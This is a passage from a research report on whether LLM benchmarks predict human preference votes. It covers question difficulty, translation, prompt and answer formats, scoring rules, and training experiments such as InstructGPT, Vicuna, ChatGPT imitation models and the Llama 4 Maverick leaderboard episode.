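Difficulty may matter more than subject. Ni and colleagues point to ARC, whose easy and challenging parts cover the same topics but had clearly different correlations with votes. Their main results allow a more direct test because they list scores for about 35 rated models on questions from MMLU, TriviaQA (general knowledge) and DROP (reading with some arithmetic), and on a harder selection from each. The table gives Spearman correlations with votes, calculated from those scores for the ten highest-rated and the ten lowest-rated models.

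| Source of questions | Top ten, all questions | Top ten, hard questions | Bottom ten, all questions | Bottom ten, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| TriviaQA | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| DROP | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Among the strongest models, the hard questions predicted votes better in all three cases, even though there were far fewer of them. Among the weakest, they did worse for MMLU and DROP, but not for TriviaQA. The ten weakest models scored between 17% and 39% on the hard MMLU questions, close to the 25% that guessing would give. With ten models in each group, none of these differences is conclusive, but the pattern fits the S-shaped relation between ability and score. It means that a benchmark's correlation with votes depends on which models are compared as well as on the benchmark itself.

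A task can correlate poorly with people's preferences because its questions are too easy to separate the models. On the CommonsenseQA questions in the same collection, Qwen1.5-32B scored 88.2% and GPT-4o 86.8%, although GPT-4o was rated 161 points higher. With only about 210 questions, that difference in scores is too small to show which model is better at the task. Models also made few mistakes on PIQA, one of the specialised benchmarks, so its low correlation may not be due to its narrow subject. For the four Llama 2 chat models, common-sense tests were among both the best and the worst predictors.

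GSM8K, ARC and HellaSwag were suitable for small open models in 2024. Llama 3.1 70B already scored 87%, 80% and 86% on them in English, and the leading models of 2026 are far stronger, so the high correlations in these studies are weak evidence of how well the same benchmarks would rank current models.

### Contamination and command of the language

Thellmann and colleagues suggest contamination as one reason for HellaSwag's low correlation in English. If some developers had trained on the English test questions, their models' scores would have risen without any gain in popularity, and a new translation would be less affected. But developers could also have trained on the other four benchmarks, which are public and in English too. Those benchmarks' English correlations are within 0.03 of the average for the other seven languages, while HellaSwag's is 0.28 lower. Contamination could explain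 this only if it were much worse for HellaSwag than for the others, and neither the scores nor the votes can show whether it was.

Another possible explanation is fluency. Choosing the most natural continuation of a sentence, as HellaSwag requires, takes a good feel for the language, and the 17 models differ greatly in this outside English. Phi-3-medium averaged 64% on HellaSwag in Germanic languages, including English, but only 41% in Slavic ones. Gemma 2 27B fell much less, from 76% to 70%. Fluency also affects votes, because a Polish voter will quickly notice when a model writes poor Polish. All 17 models are fluent in English, so differences in their English HellaSwag scores reflect less that voters would notice.

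This would also explain why the correlations in Polish are high on every task, but not why those in Czech are mostly the lowest. The Czech ratings are less precise, since the votes separated the 17 models into only nine ranks, compared with 13 in Polish. That could explain part of the gap between two related languages with similar numbers of votes, but probably not all of it.

### Translation

Wu and colleagues argue that poor translation weakens the correlation for tasks that depend on the details of language, but that the correlation still holds for reasoning tasks. Their own results count against this, because the machine-translated ARC and HellaSwag had high correlations, while the professionally translated XNLI and XQuAD had the lowest or nearly the lowest.

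Wu and colleagues compared a machine translation of MMLU with GlobalMMLU, which includes human translations. The correlation with votes was higher for GlobalMMLU in every language, but only by 0.004 to 0.028. Thellmann and colleagues compared their DeepL translations with the older set that Wu's team used. The two sets had almost equal automatic quality scores, at 0.821 and 0.819, and models got both versions of a question right or both wrong in 77% of cases. Translation quality is therefore unlikely to explain why MMLU's correlation in French was 0.80 in one study and 0.40 in the other.

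Questions written for a particular country may predict votes better than translated ones. CMMLU, a collection of questions from Chinese exams, had a correlation of 0.68 with Chinese votes, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for the two translations of MMLU. Wu and colleagues recommend local benchmarks based on this result, which comes from one benchmark in one language, although the study of Basque models supports the same conclusion. Chinese voters also favoured models trained by Chinese companies. Qwen1.5-7B, from Alibaba, was rated 61 points above Llama 3 8B in Chinese and 96 points below it in French. The same models would do better on an exam that tests knowledge of China and its language, and that alone would raise the exam's correlation with Chinese votes.

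## Few-shot prompts, answer format and scoring rules

Benchmarks differ from conversations in format as well as subject matter. Someone who wants to know how glucose gets into a muscle cell types the question and reads the answer. A benchmark puts the same question after five solved ones, adds four possible answers and records one letter. Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024) describe the limits of this format in *Beyond Probabilities*. The options stop a model from making mistakes it would have made on its own. Nobody marks the explanation, which can be wrong even when the letter is right, or checks whether the text is clear and helpful. Some requests, such as a short story or holiday ideas that fit several conditions, can't be turned into multiple-choice questions.

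A benchmark that omits all of this could still rank models as voters do if both rankings reflect the same general ability. But that agreement would be hard to rely on if small changes in format changed the models' order.

### Option probabilities and written answers

Lyu and colleagues scored the same questions by the probability of each option's letter, by the probability of each option's full text, and by the option the model chose in a written answer. They tested ten models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and included no solved examples in the prompt. The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA and the reading test Belebele.

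The methods often gave different answers. On MMLU, the most probable letter matched the written answer on 84.5% of questions for the largest Llama 2 chat model, but on only 39.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Agreement was usually higher for chat models than for base models, though Mistral was an exception.

Two scoring methods can disagree on many questions and still give a model similar scores, because questions it gets right only under one method can offset those it gets right only under the other. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model's written answer differed from its most probable letter on almost a quarter of the MMLU questions, yet it scored 47.0% on written answers and 48.5% by letter probability. For predicting preference, the order of the models matters more than their individual answers. The table gives Spearman correlations between rankings, calculated from the published accuracies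 of the ten models.

| Benchmark | Letter probabilities and written answers | Complete-option probabilities and written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| MMLU | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.82 | −0.05 |

Either kind of probability could have replaced written answers on Belebele. On TruthfulQA, scoring by the probability of complete options was useless, because all ten models scored between 25% and 35% that way, while their written answers ranged from 13% to 61%. Whether probability scoring can replace written answers therefore varies by benchmark, and a developer can't tell without running both.

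Two other papers studied models after post-training. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities misrepresent the answers these models write. It also found that the probabilities depend more on the prompt's format than the written answers do, and favour particular letters more. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers generally score higher on MMLU than answers read from first-token probabilities.

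Adding solved examples to the prompt makes the test even less like conversation. When Lyu and colleagues added between one and five examples to Belebele prompts, probabilities and written answers agreed less for all four models they tried. This is evidence that few-shot scores poorly describe how models behave without examples, but it doesn't show that the scores rank models badly. Thellmann and colleagues used few-shot accuracy and still found an average correlation of 0.76 between MMLU scores and votes. Ni and colleagues gave base models five examples and chat models none, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the base models' scores and those of the chat models built from them. Both sets of scores measure accuracy, however, so this result doesn't show whether people would like the chat models.

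Lyu and colleagues also compared accuracy on each MMLU subject with Chatbot Arena votes for five of their models. The correlation was highest in social subjects such as politics and public relations, and lowest in college mathematics, formal logic and college physics. Five models are too few to support this pattern, since two or three of the 57 subjects would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.90 by chance alone.

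### The wording of the prompt

The wording of a benchmark's instructions can affect scores more than the choice of model. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the same questions with 12 different sets of instructions. On the harder part of ARC, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored anywhere from 25% to 90% when a program compared the probabilities of the options. Labelling the options with numbers instead of letters was enough to reverse the ranking of the four open models.

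Most of this instability came from the scoring method. When the models wrote out their answers and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked them against the correct ones, the standard deviation of Gemma's accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. The average Spearman correlation between the four open models' rankings under different instructions rose from 0.30 with probability scoring to 0.92 when Gemini checked the written answers.

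The improvement was smaller on hard questions. On GPQA Diamond, the same four models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.50 after the change. Including three stronger proprietary models raised the correlation to 0.90, probably because those three stay ahead of the others whatever the wording. People also checked Gemma's answers to 50 questions per benchmark. On ARC, 86% of the questions had the same verdict under all 12 sets of instructions, but on GPQA Diamond only 52% did. Wording therefore still affects the questions near the limit of what a model can do, which are the ones that separate similar models.

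Hua and colleagues let the models write their answers and also had another model mark them, so their multiple-choice results can't show which change helped more. On MATH, where the models wrote their answers under both marking methods, a program that recognises equivalent expressions produced rankings as stable as those from the marking model, so careful marking may be enough without a second model. Rewording the questions seems to affect rankings less. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing changed accuracy but left the order of models largely intact.

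### The order of the options

A model that always answers A would get 25% on a four-option test with evenly placed answers, without reading the questions. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tests for this behaviour by asking every question once for each rotation of its options. In the question about glucose, the correct protein, GLUT4, would appear once under each letter. A model that knows the answer picks GLUT4 every time, so its letter changes with each rotation. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the content of the chosen option changes between rotations.

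Across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a Spearman correlation of −0.95. Part of this is arithmetic, because a question that flips is answered wrongly in at least one of its four orderings, so a model with 95% accuracy can flip on at most 4 × 5% = 20% of questions. But Ok and colleagues found the same relationship where this limit had no effect, and within each test the models flipped mostly when they were unsure, on questions where their two leading options were close in probability.

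One common correction estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides that preference out. This spreads the answers that flip more evenly over the letters but removes few of them. Another correction runs each question again with the options reversed and multiplies the two probabilities for each option. This removes about a third of the flips, and fewer models swap places in the ranking, but some questions stop flipping only because the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

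The order of the answer options matters little for current leading models. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that shuffling the options changed the results on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for frontier models and 25% to 30% for small ones. Gains and losses were about equal, so average accuracy hardly changed. Order effects can add noise to a comparison of small models, but they are unlikely to explain why the best models rank differently by accuracy than by votes.

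### Answering without the question

Shuffling the options can't remove clues in their wording. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick correct answers from the options without seeing the questions.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without the question | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 87% | 25% |
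| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |

MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has up to ten options per question instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra ones. That may explain why correct answers are easier to spot, relative to random guessing, in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU.

These figures show what a model could do after special training, not what chat models normally do. Without that training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may ignore such clues. The clues don't depend on where the correct answer appears, though. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave three models only the answer options from 400 legal questions, and put the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. The models' accuracy stayed within about two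 percentage points of their accuracy with the original order.

### Matching free answers to a reference

The obvious remedy is to remove the options. In answer matching, the model is given only the question and writes an answer, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as the correct option. The second model only has to recognise a paraphrase, so it needs no expertise in the subject.

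Chandak and colleagues first tested this on difficult problems from MATH, where a program can check a written answer exactly. They measured agreement with the program on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A multiple-choice version of the problems reached only 0.26, and 85% of its errors gave the model credit for problems it could not solve without the answer choices. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 when it judged the written answers without a reference answer, and 0.98 when it matched them to one. Even a matching model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which people graded, the best matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as two graders agreed with each other.

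The rankings of 17 models also changed. Several proprietary chat models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose when they had to write their own answers, while some open models, such as Llama 4 Scout and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, fell. Chandak and colleagues suggest that companies tune their proprietary models for chat. If so, answer matching might also predict preference better than multiple choice does, but the study didn't compare either ranking with votes.

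Answer matching cost no more to run than the multiple-choice version, because models wrote longer responses when given options. Its main drawback is that it rules out many questions. Some, such as "Which of these is true?", can't be answered without the options, and others have several correct answers. Chandak and colleagues report that removing such questions cut the data by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics. A benchmark converted this way covers less of what people ask, even though its format is closer to a conversation.

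### One question under several scoring rules

Researchers can also keep the answer options and change how models earn points. *Check The Scoreboard* tested 31 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level subjects. It compared ordinary accuracy with six scoring schemes from education.

Under negative marking, a model may decline to answer. A correct answer scores 1 point, no answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of options. With four options, a blind guess scores ¼ × 1 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0 on average.

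Under answer until correct, the prompt lists the model's earlier wrong choices and asks again. The score is

(r − 1)/(n − 1)

where r is the number of options still available when the model finds the correct one. With four options, success on the first attempt earns 1, on the second ⅔, on the third ⅓ and on the fourth nothing.

Here are the scores that four invented models would earn on the question about glucose, where the correct answer is A.

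| What the model does | Ordinary accuracy | Negative marking | Answer until correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chooses C, then A | 0 | −⅓ | ⅔ |
| Chooses C, then B, then D, then A | 0 | −⅓ | 0 |
| Declines if allowed, otherwise chooses C, then A | 0 | 0 | ⅔ |

Ordinary accuracy gives the last three models the same score. Negative marking favors the one that abstains when it is unsure, and answer-until-correct scoring favors the two that need few further attempts after a wrong answer.

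In two more schemes, the model rules out wrong options, with or without a penalty for ruling out the correct one. In another, it gives low, medium or high confidence along with its answer. High confidence earns 3 points for a correct answer and loses 6 for a wrong one, and is the best choice only when the model has more than an 80% chance of being right. In the last scheme, the model gives a probability for every option.

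Some scoring schemes barely change the ranking of models. On ARC, rephrasing the ordinary instructions gave a ranking with a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the original, and shuffling the options gave 0.96. Negative marking (0.94) and confidence levels (0.95) had a similarly small effect. Correlations were lower for answer until correct and the scheme with probabilities (both 0.86), and for the two elimination schemes (0.80).

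Changing the prompt or scoring rule can reorder models without making the ranking more meaningful. Every prompt required the answer in JSON, a structured format for data, and some models seem to have had trouble with it. Llama 3.1 70B scored zero on ARC when it had to give probabilities, although it answered 88.5% of the same questions correctly in the ordinary way. On MMLU, the rephrased instructions raised Llama 3.1 405B from 69% to 79% and lowered the 70B model from 75% to 69%, which reversed their order.

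### Whether another scoring rule predicts votes better

Answer-until-correct scoring often matched Chatbot Arena's ranking most closely. The clearest figures come from ARC and cover only the GPT and open models. Ordinary accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 with the Arena ranking, and answer-until-correct scoring had 0.86. A simpler variant, in which a model answered once and then judged whether its answer was right, reached 0.89.

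*Check The Scoreboard* attributes the gain to self-correction, citing research which found that users like models that adapt to feedback. The scores partly support this. A model that guessed without repeating itself, and had as many attempts as options, would average 0.5 under answer-until-correct scoring. Command R7B got 0.17 on SuperGPQA, so it must often have repeated rejected answers, broken the required format or run out of attempts. Users would dislike the first two in conversation. But the scheme also rewards partial knowledge, because a model that ranks the correct option second will usually find it on the second attempt, whether or not it has learned anything from the feedback.

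The gain could also be chance. The comparison covers at most 22 models, which gives approximate 95% intervals of 0.55 to 0.91 for accuracy, 0.69 to 0.94 for answer until correct and 0.75 to 0.95 for self-review. These overlap heavily, but because the schemes ranked the same models, overlap alone doesn't show whether the gain is chance. In the published ARC scores, accuracy and answer until correct have a rank correlation of about 0.87 across these 22 models. Given that correlation, a gap as large as the one between 0.79 and 0.86 would arise by chance about 25% of the time if the two schemes predicted votes equally well. For self-review, the figure would be between 5% and 10% if its ranking matches the accuracy ranking about as closely.

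Two models account for most of the difference between the two rankings. Among the 22, GPT-4.1 rises from eleventh by accuracy to third under answer until correct, and GPT-5 Mini falls from second to eleventh. Their answer-until-correct scores are 0.986 and 0.981, a gap that another sample of 1,000 questions could easily reverse. All the results come from a single run, and answer until correct was the best of several schemes, which tends to exaggerate its advantage. It also had the highest agreement on MMLU and SuperGPQA, which makes a fluke of the ARC questions less likely, but all three results rely on mostly the same models and the same votes.

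The advantage over ordinary accuracy was larger for technical requests, such as mathematics and expert questions, than for creative writing. A new scoring rule can extract more information from an exam question about what a model knows and how it handles mistakes, but not about whether it writes well, because the exam has no writing tasks.

Repeated attempts are also expensive. The table shows the median number of tokens that models read and wrote.

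| Benchmark | Read, ordinary accuracy | Read, answer until correct | Written, ordinary accuracy | Written, answer until correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 207 | 492 | 122 | 168 |
| MMLU | 277 | 1,363 | 186 | 436 |
| SuperGPQA | 1,602 | 45,695 | 1,236 | 4,088 |

Three models would have needed up to a week to finish SuperGPQA this way, so the study left them out. Self-review needs only two steps, so it is more practical for a larger test.

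### Choosing questions that resemble real queries

Ni and colleagues instead changed which questions count in their benchmark, MixEval. They searched Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, for sentences in which people asked for something. The language model Vicuna 33B found about 20,000 candidates, GPT-4 labelled them as real queries or not, and the researchers trained Vicuna on those labels. The improved Vicuna then found two million queries, which GPT-4 Turbo filtered further.

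The next step pairs each web query with a question from one of 18 existing benchmarks. A program converts the query and every benchmark question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then picks the question whose list has the highest dot product with the query's, subject to a limit on the length of any accompanying passage. The program might match a query about the height of a Chicago skyscraper with a trivia question about the same building. The models answer the benchmark question, which has a known answer, and never receive the web query.

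MixEval contains 4,000 questions chosen this way, and MixEval-Hard contains 1,000 of them, mainly ones that otherwise accurate models got wrong. Their Spearman correlations with Chatbot Arena in May 2024 were 0.93 and 0.96, higher than those of any other benchmark in the comparison. Running MixEval took about 6% of the time and cost of running MMLU.

Neither figure is evidence about multiple-choice questions alone, because 31% of MixEval comes from TriviaQA and 12% from DROP, which both ask for short written answers. GPT-3.5 scored those answers, and in the multiple-choice part it identified which option the model had chosen. MixEval is therefore partly an early form of answer matching.

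The matching seems to help. Ni and colleagues built another mixture with the same proportion of questions from each benchmark, but picked the questions at random. Its correlation with votes was clearly lower, and hardly better than that of a mixture with equal numbers from every benchmark. The benefit must therefore come from the individual questions, though the ones that resemble web queries may also differ in difficulty or clarity.

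The comparison included models ranging from MPT-7B, a weak model from 2023, to GPT-4o, and this wide range raised both correlations. They are lower within narrower groups of models, but MixEval-Hard's drops less. Among the ten highest-rated models in the published results, the correlation with ratings is 0.66 for MixEval and 0.92 for MixEval-Hard. Among the next ten, it is 0.47 for MixEval and 0.73 for MixEval-Hard.

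### The 2025 re-test

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (November 2025) compared tests of chat quality using 23 models and Chatbot Arena's rankings from April 2025. All the tests correlated less strongly with votes than they had at release. The drop was especially large for MixEval and for AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges open-ended answers. The table gives Spearman correlations with Chatbot Arena's ranking, with and without style control, which adjusts for features such as length and formatting.

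| Test | How it marks answers | With style control | Without style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | A program checks whether the answer follows instructions | 0.919 | 0.893 |
| Arena-Hard | A language model judges open-ended answers | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| MixEval-Hard | Comparison with known answers | 0.816 | 0.727 |
| AlpacaEval | A language model judges open-ended answers | 0.761 | 0.839 |

Style control can't explain why MixEval-Hard's correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.816, because the correlation is even lower without it. Chance is also unlikely to explain the drop. With 23 models, the interval for 0.816 runs from about 0.61 to 0.92, and a drop this large from a correlation based on about 35 models would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

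The researchers suggest that stronger models are harder to rank. This is consistent with MixEval-Hard's correlation with votes, which was only about 0.49 among the ten most popular models. However, the sample ranged from 10th to 119th place on Chatbot Arena, so it was not limited to models of similar ability.

Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o both scored 62.2% on MixEval-Hard, but voters ranked them 56th and 17th. Llama 3.1 405B had the highest score but came 22nd in the votes. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored nearly ten points below Llama 3 70B but ranked 24 places above it. Another possible explanation for these differences is that MixEval-Hard draws heavily on factual questions, which may favour large models with broad knowledge over smaller ones that handle requests well. Training on benchmark questions could also have raised some models' scores without improving their rank in the votes. Ni and colleagues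 guard against this by periodically drawing new selections of questions, but these come from the same public benchmarks, so a developer who had trained on those would still gain.

IFEval, the best single predictor in the table when style is controlled, tests no specialised knowledge. It contains 541 requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Adding MixEval-Hard with equal weight did not improve the prediction for these models. When the researchers averaged each model's ranks on the two benchmarks, the correlation with votes was 0.900, slightly below the 0.919 for IFEval alone.

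The study's own benchmark, AlignEval, shows that a test with fixed options can help predict which chat models people prefer. The model being tested reads a request and two answers and picks the better answer. Its choice is then compared with one that GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet made earlier. The version based on GPT-4o's choices had a correlation of 0.856 with the style-controlled ranking, and the version based on Claude's had a correlation of 0.885, both higher than MixEval-Hard's. Each version may favour models from the company whose model made the earlier choices, since the GPT-4o version ranked an earlier GPT-4o second and the Claude version ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first.

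## Training experiments that separate accuracy from preference

Researchers can test whether training a model to score higher on MMLU also makes people like it more by changing only the model's training and measuring both accuracy and preference. A correlation between the two measures can't answer that question. Few experiments do this cleanly, and several use a language model as the judge instead of people. In most of them, one measure changed a lot while the other barely changed or fell.

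### InstructGPT and the public task collections

The earliest of these experiments predates ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, post-trained OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, in several ways and had paid raters compare the results. The main recipe, InstructGPT, had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
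2. Contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings.
3. GPT-3 answered about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues trained two more copies of GPT-3, one on FLAN and one on T0. These are public collections of language tasks, such as classification and question answering, that include a written instruction for each task. Many benchmarks consist of similar tasks. They trained each copy on 896,000 examples and used their reward model to choose the best version of each, which should have made the raters like both copies more.

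Raters still preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN copy's 78% of the time and to the T0 copy's 79% of the time. They also preferred a version of GPT-3 that had completed only the first training step. The FLAN copy won 29.8% of comparisons against that version and the T0 copy won 26.8%, although the paper describes both copies as only slightly worse. Training on about 13,000 prompts with human answers therefore raised preference more than training on nearly a million task examples.

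Ouyang and colleagues explain this partly by what customers asked for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of requests to OpenAI's models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A typical request might be for a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach, and classification tasks don't train a model to write one. The raters' tastes don't seem to explain the result, because contractors who produced no training data favoured InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 about as often as those who did.

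Ouyang and colleagues published no benchmark scores for the FLAN and T0 copies, so the comparison shows that training on benchmark-like tasks did little for preference, but not how much it raised accuracy. Another comparison in the same paper includes both measures. The third step of training had lowered several benchmark scores, so the researchers made a second version by also continuing to train GPT-3 on its original training text. The table gives zero-shot scores.

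| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Human feedback only | Human feedback plus original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choose the best continuation) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD v2 (answer from a passage) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (answer from a passage, with arithmetic) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

Adding the original text raised HellaSwag accuracy by 6.4 percentage points but barely changed raters' preferences. The feedback-only version was less accurate on HellaSwag than GPT-3, but raters liked it far more. SQuAD and DROP are weaker evidence because they score the overlap between a written answer and a short reference. A chatty answer can therefore lose points even when it contains the right fact. HellaSwag avoids this problem because its scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to fixed options.

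### Vicuna's training data

A year later, Zheng and colleagues tested how much conversation data it takes to turn LLaMA into a good chat model. Vicuna is a version of LLaMA trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Post-training data (tokens) | MMLU | MT-Bench grade from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2% | 2.74 |
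| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1% | 4.54 |
| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3% | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1% | 6.00 |

Training LLaMA on the selected conversations more than doubled its MT-Bench grade but raised its MMLU accuracy by only 2.1 points. Training on the full set instead raised accuracy by a further 9.8 points but the grade by only 0.05. Alpaca was trained on about as much text as the Vicuna model that used the selected conversations. It scored higher than that model on MMLU, but GPT-4 graded it 1.4 points lower on MT-Bench.

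Zheng and colleagues conclude that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 rates highly, though again no person graded the answers. MT-Bench may also be too coarse to show an improvement that users would notice after longer use.

### Models that imitated ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment with human raters. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared the new models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each prompt, and the majority decided. The workers rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

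But accuracy on MMLU, the coding test HumanEval and the factual test Natural Questions stayed flat or fell as the models trained on more conversations. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. When the researchers instead trained LLaMA on 6,000 short questions and answers in the benchmark's style, it scored 27.

Part of this contrast may come from how Natural Questions is scored. It gives credit only for an exact match, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose points for correct facts, while one trained on short answers gains. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between conversational training and the benchmarks' format. Such a conflict could exaggerate the fall from 20 to 15, but it doesn't explain why the models remained so far behind ChatGPT on several kinds of test.

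The researchers believe that the raters missed factual errors. One example prompt was about how one training algorithm, actor-critic, improves on another, called REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the imitation model both gave an overview, then a list of differences, then a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, while the imitation model's was wrong throughout. A reader who doesn't know the algorithms would find it hard to tell the two answers apart.

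Measurements of style support this explanation. Before training, LLaMA wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did, and afterwards it did so in 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT itself also contained a list in 83% of those cases. GPT-4 judged that 98% of the trained model's answers had an authoritative tone, up from 57% before training.

The conclusion that the raters were misled is still an inference from low benchmark scores, similar style and selected examples. A direct test would have had experts count the errors in the same 255 pairs of answers. The researchers had also removed coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably, though a weaker model's mistakes might have been easier to demonstrate on those prompts. When GPT-4 judged the answers, its ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings, which suggests that its high grades for Vicuna could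 also partly reflect style.

### Training on a voting site's data

These results come from models that are now long out of date, but a 2025 experiment found much the same with a stronger base model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much a developer gains from having Chatbot Arena's data. The researchers post-trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model, each on about 166,000 examples (1,300 steps of 128). Only the share of examples from Chatbot Arena differed. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instructions, mathematics, code and several languages.

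The researchers tested each copy on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, which come from Chatbot Arena users. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against the same opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 200 rating points on the Bradley–Terry scale. MMLU accuracy fell slightly and showed no consistent trend with the amount of Arena data. With 500 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance in the choice of prompts can't explain the gain. The researchers trained each mixture only once, and a repeat might change the small differences on MMLU.

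Chatbot Arena's operators objected to how the paper used this result. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, with no human votes. It concludes that the evidence doesn't support a claim of a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena itself. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. LMArena runs the leaderboard, and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on it.

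The objection is right that the experiment measured GPT-4o's judgments rather than human votes. The researchers defend Arena-Hard by citing its 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking, but that figure describes existing models from many developers. It doesn't show that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with voters as it did with GPT-4o, just as MMLU's correlation with votes doesn't show that raising a model's MMLU score would win votes. A large gain with GPT-4o makes some gain with voters likely, but the size of that gain is unknown.

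The researchers also interpret the flat MMLU score as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had learned the patterns of one test instead of becoming generally better. This concern has some basis. Of the prompts that people sent to Chatbot Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a developer with the December data would already have seen some of the January prompts. But MMLU is a poor test of overfitting, because a model that had become better at every kind of conversation without learning any new facts would also have a flat score. Testing the model on requests from another source, such as Compar:IA, would separate the two explanations.

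### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, people voted on two versions of one model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In its announcement, which the blogger Simon Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, Meta praised the model's benchmark results and added that an "experimental chat version" had a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena. That rating put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta released a different version to the public.

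On 8 April, the site's operators said that Meta had customised the experimental version to suit human preference and should have made this clearer. In the same statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), they published more than 2,000 of that version's battles and promised to add the released model. Four days later, the released model was in 32nd place (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). It ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Digital Watch, *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*).

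The fall of 30 places exaggerates the drop in rating, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal ratings. Luck may also have helped the experimental version. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 versions that Meta had tested privately before the launch, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually a little too high. LMArena estimates this effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. When the paper's researchers secretly entered two identical copies of a model, the copies' ratings differed by 17 points, with four other models between them. An 11-point advantage would therefore account for a few places, and most of the 30 must come from real differences between the two versions.

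Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time of its release. The index and the voting leaderboard list different models, so this doesn't prove that the model did better on benchmarks than with voters. To show that Meta had raised preference without changing accuracy, we would also need the experimental version's scores on the same benchmarks. Assuming that both versions share a base model, the case shows that post-training can greatly change a model's rank in the votes.

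### Why base models still predict the ranking

Ni and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between base models' MixEval scores and those of the chat models built from them, which seems to contradict the findings above. They suggest that the abilities a model gains in its first stage of training may affect people's preferences more than anything it learns afterwards.

The argument also relies on the correlation of 0.93 between chat models' MixEval scores and their ratings. If both figures held for the same models, the correlation between base accuracy and chat ratings would be at least 0.77, by the formula used earlier for the Llama 2 family. Base accuracy therefore probably predicted well which chat models people would like.

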